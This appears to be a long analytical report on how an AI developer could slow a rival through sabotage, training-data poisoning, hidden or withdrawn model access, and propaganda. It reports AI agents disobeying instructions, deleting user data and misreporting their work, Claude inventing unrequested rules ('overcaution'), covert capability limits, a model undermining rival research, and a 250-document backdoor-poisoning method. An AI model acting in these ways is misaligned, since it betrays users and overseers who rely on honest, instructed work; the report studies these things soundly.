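Cooling and power are poor targets for a saboteur who wants to stay hidden. Hendrycks and colleagues class attacks on them as overt, a step above covert sabotage on their scale of severity. A might disguise one breakdown as an accident, but B would know at once that its machines had stopped, and could repair the equipment and resume training from its last saved checkpoint.

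Very few factories make advanced AI chips, so a company that sabotaged one would probably delay its own orders too. Sabotaging a factory is more useful to a national project whose rival makes its own chips.

Tampering with the training process could delay B the most, because saved copies of the model help only if B knows which ones to trust. If the tampering began six weeks before B noticed, the last six weekly copies may all be bad. B also has to find the cause, or the next run could fail in the same way.

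B would quickly notice a severe fault, though, while a mild one would do little harm. Suppose A secretly slows B's training by 10%, and B's overall progress slows by the same amount. A's lead then grows by about three days a month, so A would have to keep this up for 20 months to extend its lead by two months.

Insiders can get past defences that would stop an outside hacker. Hendrycks and colleagues mention well-placed employees and people extorted by a state, and they describe the problem as having no purely technical solution, because a developer has to balance security against productivity. A company could also bribe a competitor's employee, but a lead in AI would help it very little with that.

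B could also do itself a lot of harm while looking for a saboteur. It might suspend good researchers or restrict everyone's access to code. A national project might exclude foreigners, and according to the paper, Chinese nationals would necessarily make up a large fraction of the top researchers in an American one. Losing those researchers could set B back more than a spoiled training run would, even if none of them had done anything wrong.

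### What Stuxnet achieved

The best-measured precedent is Stuxnet, a computer worm that most experts attribute to the United States and Israel. It made the centrifuges at Natanz, where Iran enriched uranium, spin at damaging speeds while the operators saw normal readings. Centrifuges there often broke anyway, so the Iranian engineers had no immediate reason to suspect an attack.

In *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (2010), David Albright, Paul Brannan and Christina Walrond used international inspectors' reports to estimate the losses. They thought Stuxnet could well have been the reason Iran replaced about 1,000 of its nearly 9,000 installed centrifuges, or about 11%, in late 2009 or early 2010.

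Experts disagree about how much this delayed Iran. The Obama administration's internal estimates put the delay at 18 months to two years, according to David Sanger's *Obama Order Sped Up Wave of Cyberattacks Against Iran* (The New York Times, 2012), though some experts inside and outside the government were more sceptical. Ivanka Barzashka's *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* (2013) judged the evidence for a large effect circumstantial and inconclusive. She argued that any disruption was short and most likely fell between May and November 2009. Iran's enrichment capacity then grew, and she thought the attack might even have helped Iran by making it more careful about security.

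Both sides could be partly right, because Iran might have expanded even faster without Stuxnet. But the administration never published the reasoning behind its figure, and it had run the operation. Barzashka relied on public records of the plant's output, so her lower estimate seems safer.

Rebecca Slayton's *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?* (2017) estimates that Stuxnet very likely cost the attackers much more than it cost Iran. It also estimates that each side valued the stakes at about a hundred times what it spent, so the attackers probably did not care much about the price. A rich AI developer might also be willing to spend more on sabotage than it would cost a competitor.

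Time would be a bigger problem for A. *Stuxnet 0.5*, a report by the security company Symantec (2013), traced an early version of the worm to 2007 at the latest, about two years before Iran replaced the centrifuges. A developer with a four-month lead would have to prepare much faster. The worm also spread beyond Natanz, which led to its discovery by a Belarusian security company in June 2010.

### An intern at ByteDance

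In 2024 an intern interfered with the training of AI models at ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok. He was not acting for a competitor. ByteDance said in October that it had dismissed him in August for "maliciously interfering" with a model's training, according to the BBC's *TikTok owner sacks intern for sabotaging AI project*. He later admitted stopping another intern's programs but denied some of the other allegations.

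According to TechNode's *Doctoral intern dismissed for disrupting ByteDance AI training* (2024), online reports claimed that the intern had disrupted more than 8,000 chips and caused losses of millions of dollars, but ByteDance called these claims exaggerated. The company told the BBC that its commercial services and large language models were unaffected.

ByteDance nevertheless sued him for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million). TechNode's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering* (2024) reported that legal experts thought the sum matched the company's direct losses, including wasted computing power. The court found a breach of contract and ordered him to pay 500,000 yuan (about $70,000) and forfeit his wages, according to UDN's *因「嚴重違規」遭解僱…字節跳動前實習生設實驗室 獲注資3000萬美元*. ByteDance has appealed.

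The accounts differ most on how long the interference lasted. The intern says he stopped programs about five times in ten days because the other intern was taking too much of the team's computing power. ByteDance alleged in its lawsuit that the interference took place in June and July. Former colleagues published a report in October 2026 alleging that it began in March and ended only on 30 July, when staff caught him in the act. Huxiu's *双面田柯宇* (2026) relays their timeline and notes that he had not yet answered it publicly.

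The colleagues say he disrupted a small research project, which used about a hundred chips or fewer, and a video-generation model that mattered to the company's strategy. They also say the trouble affected some of the staff who maintained ByteDance's computing infrastructure. According to ifeng's *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026), the three people who signed the report had all been interns at ByteDance, and two were joint first authors of the video project. They were therefore in a position to know what happened, but they also say they were his victims.

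According to the colleagues, someone with an intern's access disrupted training for four and a half months, longer than many leads between frontier developers, though by his account it took ten days to catch him. Even the colleagues describe damage to only two projects in a very large company, and ByteDance says that its main models were not affected.

In another Chinese case, in September 2024, an engineer at a Beijing company deleted 89 terabytes of data belonging to its AI games department. Maintenance staff noticed after 17 hours, by which time the training system had stopped working, according to stheadline's *AI算法工程师做内鬼 17小时清空公司AI游戏89TB数据* (2026). The company had to suspend the department's research to repair the damage.

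The engineer logged in with an old account that still worked after his department had moved to other machines. He said he had thought the files were useless. Investigators concluded that he wanted storage space to run an acquaintance's model on his employer's chips. A court sentenced him to five years and ten months in prison. He did far more damage in one evening than the ByteDance intern admits to, but he could not have passed it off as an ordinary failure.

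### Poisoned training data

A saboteur may not need anyone inside B. Developers train their models on huge amounts of text from the public internet, so an attacker can publish text in the hope that B will collect it. This is called data poisoning. Earlier researchers assumed that the attacker would have to control a fixed percentage of the data, which would be impractical for a large model.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a collaboration between AISI, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. They trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. To the training data they added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, each meant to teach the model to produce gibberish after a particular phrase.

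A hundred documents were too few, but 250 worked at every model size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. For the largest models, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training data. One earlier study assumed control of 0.1% of the training data, which for these models would have taken about 155,000 documents of the same length.

The researchers found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the later stage in which a developer trains a model on selected examples of how to behave. They trained one model to answer harmful requests that contained a trigger phrase. The number of poisoned examples still mattered most when they increased the clean ones from 1,000 to 100,000. Developers often get fine-tuning data from outside contractors. Souly and colleagues suggest that an attacker might infiltrate these contractors, but say few researchers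 have studied how practical this would be.

This does not show that A could cripple B. The poisoned models worked normally unless the trigger appeared in their input, so B would still finish its model on time and could sell it. Frontier models are also much larger than those in the study, and the researchers did not test whether the effect would survive the full training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a smaller experiment, the trigger made a model switch from English to German, and further training on clean data slowly weakened the effect.

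Anthropic adds that it is unclear whether more harmful behaviour would need equally few documents. Earlier work found it harder to make a model write flawed code or ignore its safety training than to make it produce gibberish. An attacker's main difficulty is getting the chosen documents into the training data. Anthropic thinks defenders have a slight advantage, because the attacker has to choose the documents before B inspects its data and tests the model.

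The study may matter more for B's trust in its own models. The study's largest models were trained on the equivalent of about 155 million documents of the same length, so B would find it very hard to prove that its data didn't include 250 bad ones. That makes the false claim of tampering that Delaney describes more plausible. But B could keep selling the model for everything except sensitive work, and by making the claim, A would give up the advantage of an attack that nobody suspects.

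### How much delay A could add

If A is four months ahead and sabotage makes B waste two months on a training run, the lead grows to six months, assuming A keeps working at full speed and B recovers none of the lost time. With capability doubling every four months, A goes from twice as capable as B to about 2.8 times as capable. That would hurt B but hardly cripple it, since Zhipu AI is at least that far behind in cyber ability and is still a serious competitor.

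The same two months would matter much more if AI progress had accelerated. If capability doubled every month, extending A's lead from four months to six would take A from 16 times B's capability to 64 times. A single act of sabotage at the right moment might then be enough, provided the lead had not shrunk as progress sped up.

At today's pace, A would have to repeat the sabotage. Four successful acts, each delaying B by two months, would extend the lead from four months to a year. Suppose that every act has the same chance of discovery, that a discovered act causes no delay, and that A has to stop after the first discovery.

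| Chance of discovery each time | Successful acts before discovery, on average | Months added, on average | Chance that four acts go unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 18 | 66% |
| 20% | 4 | 8 | 41% |
| 33% | 2 | 4 | 20% |
| 50% | 1 | 2 | 6% |

Nobody knows which row is realistic. Assuming a constant chance of discovery also favours A too much, because each failure gives B more evidence and another reason to investigate. If the chance starts at 10% and doubles each time, A has only about a 9% chance of causing all four failures undetected. B would also have to lose eight months of progress in total and suspect nothing worse than bad luck.

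B would probably also recover some of the lost time, because its researchers can continue their experiments during a bad run and learn from what other developers release. If B makes up half of each delay, each act of sabotage adds only one month to A's lead, and A needs eight of them to get a year ahead. With a 20% chance of discovery each time, A would have about a 17% chance of completing all eight.

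Sabotaging B also doesn't slow a third developer. If that developer is seven weeks behind A, it will stay seven weeks behind however many of B's runs fail. To add eight months to its lead over three rivals, A would need 12 successful acts. Even with only a 10% chance of discovery each time, it would have about a 28% chance of completing them all unnoticed. By then, investigators might suspect A because it would be the only leading developer without repeated failures.

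## Cutting off or weakening the service a rival depends on

An AI company's customers may include its competitors. Engineers at developer B or its suppliers may use developer A's model to write code, analyse experiments or design chips. A can then slow B down without breaking into any systems, by refusing to serve it or by giving it worse answers. This tactic is mainly useful to companies, against competitors at home or abroad. A government could order its companies to stop serving a foreign national project, but a state that considers its project vital would be unlikely to rely on foreign companies.

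### Claude Fable 5

Anthropic did something close to this when it released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. On page 13 of the 319-page system card, a document describing the model's abilities, risks and safeguards, Anthropic announced that Fable 5 would be less helpful to people building frontier language models. The limits covered work such as designing AI chips and setting up the systems that train a model across many machines.

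Fable 5's other safeguards notified the user whenever they passed a question to the older Opus 4.8. The safeguards for AI research would not switch models or notify the user. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic's statement in the original card that the research safeguards "will not be visible to the user". These safeguards could include changing the user's request, steering the model's internal calculations or retraining a small part of the model.

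Anthropic expected the limits to affect about 0.03% of traffic, according to *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026). That figure doesn't measure how much the limits would have hurt a competitor. A single AI developer probably accounts for a tiny share of Anthropic's traffic, so the limits could have covered most of what that developer wanted from Claude.

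Anthropic cited safety, saying it feared that Claude would help other developers build equally dangerous systems "without necessarily having commensurate safeguards". Its terms of service already prohibited customers from using Claude to develop competing models, but the company wanted to stop those who would ignore the terms.

Critics thought the policy protected Anthropic's lead. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called it "secret sabotage" and said it strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopolistic behaviour. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that Anthropic would still use its best model for its own frontier research, so the frontier would keep advancing while the imbalance of power grew. Anthropic could have had both safety and competitive motives, because a limit that slows less careful developers also slows competitors.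 Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* inferred that Anthropic was mainly worried about rivals in China, and reported fears that the limits would also obstruct academic research.

Anthropic apologised the day after the release and said it would make the limits visible. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes a statement in which the company explained that users can probe a visible safeguard for weaknesses, so a robust one takes longer to build. The company said that with a hidden safeguard it could release the model sooner and block fewer innocent requests.

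The 11 June revision of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) keeps the restriction and the safety reason for it. In Anthropic's own apps, a flagged request now goes to the latest Opus model and the user sees a notice. Software that connects to Claude directly gets a refusal with a reason, unless its developer has set it to switch models automatically. Willison welcomed the change but wanted Anthropic to drop the restriction.

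One test in the card gives some idea of what a flagged customer loses. Each model tries to speed up the training of a small language model. Mythos 5, which has the same weights as Fable 5, achieved an average speed-up of 70 times, and Opus 4.8 achieved 33 times. Part of the difference arose because Opus 4.8 typically stopped after one round of further improvements, so a customer might recover some of the lost speed-up by telling the model to continue.

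A rival can get round a visible limit by sending its request to another company. If the limit is hidden, the rival might work from poor answers for weeks and blame its own engineers, as it might after covert sabotage of a training run. Anthropic's hidden limit was therefore potentially far more harmful to a competitor than a visible one, although Anthropic had weakened its effect by announcing it.

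### Fable 5.2 and the accusations of November

Anthropic weakened its own model, Fable 5.2, before releasing it on 9 November. Playtech's *AI-ul Claude ar strica intenționat munca utilizatorilor, dar Anthropic neagă categoric* reports that Anthropic acknowledged using training to limit some abilities that could speed up AI development. The company says this does not affect ordinary programming. According to Infobae, Edwin Arbus, who handles communication with Anthropic's users, said the training had kept Fable 5.2's ability to do research on language models close to that of another model, Opus 5.5.

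This kind of limit applies to every customer, so Anthropic does not need to identify its competitors or detect what they are doing, and B cannot avoid the limit by disguising its requests. But the limit also makes the product less useful to academics and other customers who do not compete with Anthropic.

Later that month, developers began accusing Claude of deliberately spoiling their work. Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic Insists Claude Isn’t Secretly Sabotaging Code As Dating App Posts Receipts* (2026) describes two of the main cases. A pixel artist known as Astropulse had built one image model with Claude and another with Google's Gemini 4 Neon. Claude's version still produced broken images after 24,000 training steps, while the Gemini version produced clean ones after 4,000. He said Claude had ignored his instructions and built something different from what it had described.

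That is one comparison, made by someone who had already read the accusations, and a single mistake early in the project could explain the result. To show that Claude was at fault, someone would have to repeat the task many times with each model and have people judge the results without knowing which model produced them. Even then, a poor result could mean that Claude lacked the ability, perhaps because of Anthropic's announced limits, rather than that it was secretly holding back.

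In the other case, Jake Kozloski, who runs a matchmaking company called Keeper, published records of how Claude had handled members' preferences about looks. On 20 October, Keeper's head of machine learning told Claude to keep every preference unless it made the matching less accurate, and Claude agreed. Within two hours, AI agents working for Claude had set aside the preferences about ethnicity and skin tone. Two days later, Claude told an engineer that the skin-tone preferences would stay. An agent that reviewed the code then advised leaving the decision to a person, but another agent deleted the skin-tone preferences anyway.

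Keeper says about 6.5% of members who had described the looks they wanted lost those preferences entirely. If the records are accurate, Claude disobeyed instructions and misreported what it had done, which would be a serious fault in a tool used for research. But the records are poor evidence that Anthropic was attacking competitors, because Keeper runs a dating service. The same rule threw out preferences about freckles and other features that Keeper's model does not track, which looks more like bad programming than a plan.

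Kozloski had found the problem by telling Gemini 4 Neon to check whether Claude had sabotaged the code, and a prompt like that makes a yes more likely. Other users cited Claude's own apologies, but Playtech quotes Drew Breunig, the founder of Cmpnd, who warned that a chatbot may accept blame even when its original decision was justified.

Arbus denied that Anthropic had trained Claude to sabotage work. He attributed some of the complaints to "overcaution", in which Claude makes up rules during a long task and keeps following them after they stop being useful. Anthropic had seen this in Fable 5, in Opus 5.5 and in its own projects. This explanation fits the Keeper case well, but the public evidence can't settle the dispute, because outsiders have only Anthropic's word for what it did in training and Arbus did not say how many conversations the hidden limits of June had affected.

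Suspicion harms Anthropic even if its denial is true. According to Playtech, the entrepreneur Pietro Schirano built a tool called "DoNotSabotage" that stops tasks from reaching Claude.

### A leader's model inside a rival

A model with aims of its own could also interfere with another frontier developer's training or safety research, even if no one at the company that built it wanted it to. Anthropic's June card lists this among the ways Claude could cause serious harm, under the heading "Undermining R&D within other high-resource AI developers".

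Anthropic lists three reasons to think this unlikely and rates how much each one reduces the risk.

| Reason | Anthropic's rating |
|---|---|
| Claude probably has no consistent aim of undermining research | Moderate |
| The terms of service and the Fable 5 limits discourage competitors from using it for such work | Moderate |
| The competitor would probably notice clumsy actions or read the model's visible reasoning | Weak |

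There is little evidence for the first reason as it applies to competitors. Anthropic relied on "a few very lightweight assessments" to judge whether Claude would behave differently when working for another developer. In its tests, models tended to be more favourable towards Anthropic than towards other frontier developers, though Anthropic did not think this amounted to a tendency to undermine those developers.

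Outside testers also wrote the first steps of some tasks so that the model appeared to have already begun compromising research. Mythos 5 continued compromising it more often than earlier models had. Anthropic does not consider this actively dangerous, because the testers had written those first steps themselves.

The body of the June card rates the overall risk from misaligned models as "very low", though its summary calls the risk "low". In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 changed the rating to "low rather than very low", because incidents during cybersecurity tests had made the company less certain. These ratings cover every way a misaligned model might cause a catastrophe, so B can learn little from them about its own risk.

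They also concern accidents. If A deliberately trained its model to spoil competitors' work, and B gave that model access to its code, A would have something like an insider at B. But the same flaw would be in a product that many other people examine, and anyone who found it could trace it to A. B could protect itself by keeping A's model away from its most important code and having another company's model review the work.

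### Windsurf and Cursor

A can also end access openly. In June 2025 Anthropic cut off most of the direct access that Windsurf, an AI coding tool, had to Claude models, with less than a week's notice. Press reports had said that OpenAI was about to buy Windsurf, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, said it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI. Windsurf's users could still connect to Claude through their own accounts. The purchase then fell through, and Windsurf regained its access under a different owner.

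Cursor, another coding tool, had a similar dispute in 2026. SpaceX, which also owns the AI developer xAI, completed its purchase of Cursor in August. On 28 August OpenAI announced in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it intended to stop supplying Cursor on 12 November and would give it no new models before then. OpenAI said it could not trust SpaceX to respect its terms of service, because Elon Musk, who controls SpaceX, had admitted under oath that xAI had broken them through distillation. OpenAI's contract with Cursor gave it a limited period to cancel after a change of owner.

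The threat to Cursor was limited. OpenAI's models handled only about 5% of its user traffic, according to Cursor co-founder Michael Truell, quoted in The Indian Express' *The SpaceX-Cursor acquisition just cost developers access to OpenAI’s models*. Users could also install OpenAI's own coding tool inside Cursor or connect through their own OpenAI accounts, though Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is leaving Cursor in November* notes that the second method would not work for some features, including autocomplete. After OpenAI announced that it was leaving, its competitor Anthropic immediately promised to keep adding computing power for Claude in Cursor, as Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* reported.

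OpenAI never carried out the threat. On 12 November it extended Cursor's access without setting a new end date, according to Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*. On 2 December it announced a new agreement with SpaceX, which had by then renamed the tool Grok Build. *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) reports that the tool will offer the whole GPT-6 family, including OpenAI's flagship, Astra. It adds that the agreement includes stronger protections governing how SpaceX may use the models and their outputs.

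OpenAI did not explain why it changed its mind. Clubic repeats guesses from TechCrunch, including that OpenAI wanted the revenue before selling shares to the public, and that SpaceX hoped to rent data-centre capacity to OpenAI. Anthropic reportedly already pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for capacity. If that is right, SpaceX could retaliate by withholding computing power from a developer that cut it off.

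### How much a rival would lose

How much B loses depends on the best model it can still use. That might be its own model, another company's, or an open-weight model it has already downloaded, which nobody can take back. The table below converts the earlier estimates of how far behind the other models are into points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Cunningham and colleagues' figures imply that each point makes research at most about 9% more productive.

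| Best model B can still use | Points lost | Research productivity lost, at most | Growth in A's lead per month, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another company's, seven weeks behind | 2 | 15% | 4 to 5 days |
| Open-weight, four months behind | 8 | 50% | 15 days |

These estimates are probably too high. The 9% comes from engineers' reports of their own productivity, and the last column assumes that B's progress slows as much as its research productivity does. B would lose nothing if its own model were as good as the alternatives. The cut-off would hurt most if B were well behind and did most of its research with A's model.

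As the two rows show, A's gain depends heavily on whether B can buy a similar model elsewhere. If another company sells one almost as good, A gains a few days a month and loses a customer. B would be in the second row only if every other leading developer also refused to sell to it, or if A led all of them by about four months. A foreign rival may also keep its access despite a ban, as Anthropic's accusations against three Chinese developers suggest.

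### The law on refusal to deal

B could sue, but in the United States it would usually lose. The Supreme Court held in *Colgate* (1919) that a company may generally choose its customers, unless it is trying to create or maintain a monopoly. Section 2 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against monopolies, covers that exception.

The best precedent for B is *Aspen Skiing* (1985). The owner of three of the four ski mountains at Aspen, Colorado, stopped offering a joint ticket with the owner of the fourth and refused to sell that owner lift tickets even at full price. The Court upheld a verdict against the larger company, which had given up profitable sales to weaken a competitor. But in *Trinko* (2004) the Court described that case as at or near the outer limit of liability.

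B's case would therefore be strongest if A had served it profitably for years and then stopped for no reason except to harm it. In the Cursor dispute, OpenAI could point to broken terms of service as its reason. B would also have to show that A had monopoly power or was dangerously close to getting it, which is difficult when a different developer takes the lead every few months. If A persuaded other developers to refuse B as well, B could sue under Section 1 of the same act, which covers agreements between companies and does not require a monopoly.

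Article 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union forbids companies to abuse a dominant position. Under the Court of Justice's *Bronner* judgment (1998), a dominant company must supply a competitor only if three conditions hold: refusing would probably eliminate all competition from that competitor, the company has no objective justification for refusing, and the product is indispensable because no real substitute exists. A developer that could switch to Gemini or an open-weight model would not meet the third condition.

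The court has since narrowed that test. In *Slovak Telekom* (2021) it held that the *Bronner* conditions do not apply when a dominant company supplies a competitor on unfair terms, so B might find it easier to challenge a weakened service than a complete refusal. In a 2025 case about Android Auto, Google's software for cars, the court held that a product need not be indispensable if its owner designed it for other companies to use. Developers sell access to their models for other companies to build on, so B could argue that the same reasoning applies. EU law also covers foreign companies that do business in Europe, so a European developer could use it against an American leader.

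In both places B needs to show that A is dominant, which is easiest when B has no other supplier. Cutting B off therefore carries little legal risk for A while the harm is small, and more as the harm grows. But courts are slow. The company behind the Android Auto case asked Google for access in 2018, the Italian competition authority ruled in its favour in 2021, and the Court of Justice ruled in 2025. Unless a judge ordered A to restore access during the case, B could win years after it had stopped competing.

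## Propaganda against a rival

Developer A could also try to turn other people against developer B. Propaganda here means an organised effort to change what people believe about B or how they act towards it. The claims may be true or false, and A may make them openly or through others. Propaganda can harm B only through people who act on what they hear, since it doesn't touch B's computers. The times below are rough estimates.

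| Audience | What it could do to B | How soon |
|---|---|---|
| Regulators | Investigate B, fine it or suspend a model | Weeks to years |
| Legislators | Hold hearings, or pass laws that raise B's costs | Months to years |
| Investors and lenders | Refuse B new money | Days to months |
| Customers | Cancel, or choose another developer | Days to months |
| Staff | Resign, refuse some work or leak documents | Weeks to months |

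A regulator could take B's best product off the market with one decision. Investors could do almost as much damage by withholding money, because the largest developers have promised to spend many times their annual revenue on compute. Both groups are small, and checking claims is part of their job. The general public is easier to mislead, but can hurt B only slowly or by pressuring someone with more power.

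A national project has no customers to lose and may not need private investors, so a foreign state would have to influence the politicians and public of the country running it, for example by encouraging opposition to new data centres.

### How persuasive AI models are

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 models on 76,977 adults in Britain. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with a model that was trying to change their mind, and then rated their agreement again. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average.

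Models were most persuasive when told to use facts and evidence. This shifted opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when they were told simply to be as persuasive as possible. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point on average. Conversations with GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 were 41% and 52% more persuasive, respectively, than a 200-word message from the same model.

The most persuasive models and instructions also tended to produce less accurate claims. The best combination of methods had an estimated effect of 15.9 points, and a model using it made about 22 checkable claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate. But telling a model to make things up did not make it more persuasive. If A has true criticisms of B, it would gain little by adding false ones, which B could disprove or sue over.

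*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled people in 18,978 text conversations. The researchers did not tell participants whether they were talking to a person or a model. Elite debaters, including four world champions, chose the topics, prepared for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

| Persuader | Average change in opinion | AI's advantage |
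|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Top performers in an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

The models' advantage seems to come from how much argument they can produce. They wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When limited to human speed and length, the models lost their advantage over the coached debaters.

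The same team tested AI against professional fundraisers. Participants received £1 and could give any part of it to Save the Children. Talking to AI raised the share they gave by 21.3 percentage points compared with an unrelated conversation, while talking to a fundraiser raised it by 6.6 points.

Changing someone's opinion and getting them to act appear to be different tasks. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) found that a short conversation raised the share of people who signed a real petition by 19.7 percentage points. But the methods that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. Opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while signatures came mainly from people who already did.

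If A wants people to cancel subscriptions or protest, it should therefore look for people who already dislike B. Two-thirds of voters in a November 2026 exit poll said AI would do society more harm than good, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. But those voters may dislike A as much as B.

### Persuading people who can look away

The participants in these experiments were paid volunteers. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) examines how hard it is to recruit anyone else. The researchers advertised on Meta's platforms, offering $1 for a conversation with a chatbot. Of the 8,253 people who saw the advertisement, 73 (under 1%) wrote at least two messages. The researchers estimated that showing it to 130 million American adults would win about 57,000 votes,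 or 0.04% of those who saw it.

They put the cost of persuading one voter at $48 to $74 with a chatbot and $100 with video advertisements. The advertisement figure assumes that only 1% of an advertisement's effect in an experiment would survive in real life, which was the lowest estimate from the 12 experts they asked. The median estimate, 14%, would bring the cost with advertisements down to about $7. They also assumed that the chatbot would lose none of its effect outside the experiment. Newer models are more persuasive than the ones they tested, but that alone doesn't get voters to start a conversation with a chatbot.

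Most of the effect also fades. When Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues contacted their participants again five to ten months later, AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. To shift a country's average opinion by one point for that long, A would have to hold such a conversation with more than half the population. The effect on donations was no longer detectable after four and a half months. A brief change of opinion could still help A if it came just before an important decision.

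A has an advantage over ordinary campaigners because people already choose to talk to its chatbot. It could train the chatbot to criticise B whenever someone asks which model to buy. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues warn that companies could gain influence by deciding which positions their models will argue for. But B or a journalist can ask several chatbots the same question and compare the answers, so A would have to keep the bias small or show it only to some users.

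### Influence operations so far

Covert campaigns already use AI, though the known ones have had little visible success. In 2025 Anthropic reported that a commercial service had used Claude to run more than 100 fake social media accounts and to decide when each should comment on or share a post. The accounts interacted with tens of thousands of real ones, but none of their posts went viral.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) covers several other covert campaigns and notes that operators typically combine AI with ordinary websites and social media accounts. Even if a model writes their posts at little cost, the operators still have to build an audience.

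OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes a network, probably based in China, that used ChatGPT to write social media posts opposing new data centres in the United States. OpenAI banned the accounts. American developers badly need compute, and it is slow to replace, so delaying one large site could hurt a developer more than turning thousands of people against its chatbot.

But many Americans already opposed data centres for their own reasons, especially electricity bills (HR NEWS, 2026, *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms*). It would be very hard to show that the network had stopped or delayed a particular site. OpenAI also benefits if opposition to data centres looks foreign.

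Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) also includes influence operations among the seven kinds of misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Reports like these include only the operations that a developer caught among its own users. If A ran a campaign on its own models, no supplier could notice and close the account. Social media companies might still recognise the fake accounts, and an employee might leak the plan.

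### Attack and defence in information

AI has made arguments very cheap to produce, but people have no more time to read them than before. In Chen, Kalla and colleagues' trials, each conversation cost $2.39 to $3.68, of which running the model accounted for about five cents. About 98% of the money went on finding someone to talk to, so A would save only about 2% even if its model cost nothing to run.

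The rival can answer propaganda as cheaply as the leader can produce it, and may have an advantage in replying. In experiments reported in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025), models debated each other, and the one that spoke second tended to win. The results also suggested that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. The paper leaves open whether this will hold for much more capable models.

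A reply also works only if the people who heard the accusation hear the reply too. B can expect a regulator or an investor to listen to both sides, but someone who scrolls past A's claim may never see B's response. People are poor at spotting false claims. In the comparison with expert persuaders, participants' sense that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate. B could use its own models to monitor what people say about it and draft corrections within minutes for its staff to check.

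The advantage from a slightly better model looks small. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues estimated that training a model with ten times as much compute would make it only about 1.6 points more persuasive. Further training after the main run mattered more. OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, although the two were thought to be the same size. That is a considerable gain for seven months, but a follower can get a similar one cheaply. The researchers raised a small open-weight model from about 6 points to 9 by having another model choose its most persuasive replies, which made it at least as persuasive as the older GPT-4o.

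Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) compared competing companies' models in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*. In their second experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 raised support for its side by 18.7 percentage points, GPT-5 by 15.6, Gemini 3 by 14.7 and Grok 4 by 11.8. The gap between Claude and GPT-5 could be due to chance. If it is real, a developer using GPT-5 could make up for it by reaching 20% more people. The instructions mattered more than the choice of model. GPT-5 raised support by 20.4 points when simply told to persuade, but by only 11.0 when told to rely on information.

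### Rival political committees

AI companies and their leaders already fund lawful political campaigns, and in the 2026 US elections they funded opposing ones. Leading the Future is a network of super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums on an election if they do not coordinate with the candidates. Its backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It wants light national regulation that would override state laws. According to *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026), it also aimed to punish lawmakers who pushed for state rules. Public First, funded partly by Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, supports stricter regulation.

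NDTV Profit gives these totals, with two of Leading the Future's races still undecided.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |
| Spending on Alex Bores | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |

Leading the Future's higher success rate is weak evidence of its influence, because many of its candidates were in safe seats. Its best-known victory came in June, when Bores, who had written New York's AI law, lost a Democratic primary for Congress even though the side backing him spent more. Bores said afterwards that the money "really served to elevate the issue of AI", according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026).

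In the general election, the industry's committees were much less successful in close races. Darline Graham, a Republican senator, lost in South Carolina, which Donald Trump had won by 18 points in 2024 (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Two committees had spent a combined $4.8 million backing her (UA.News, *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*).

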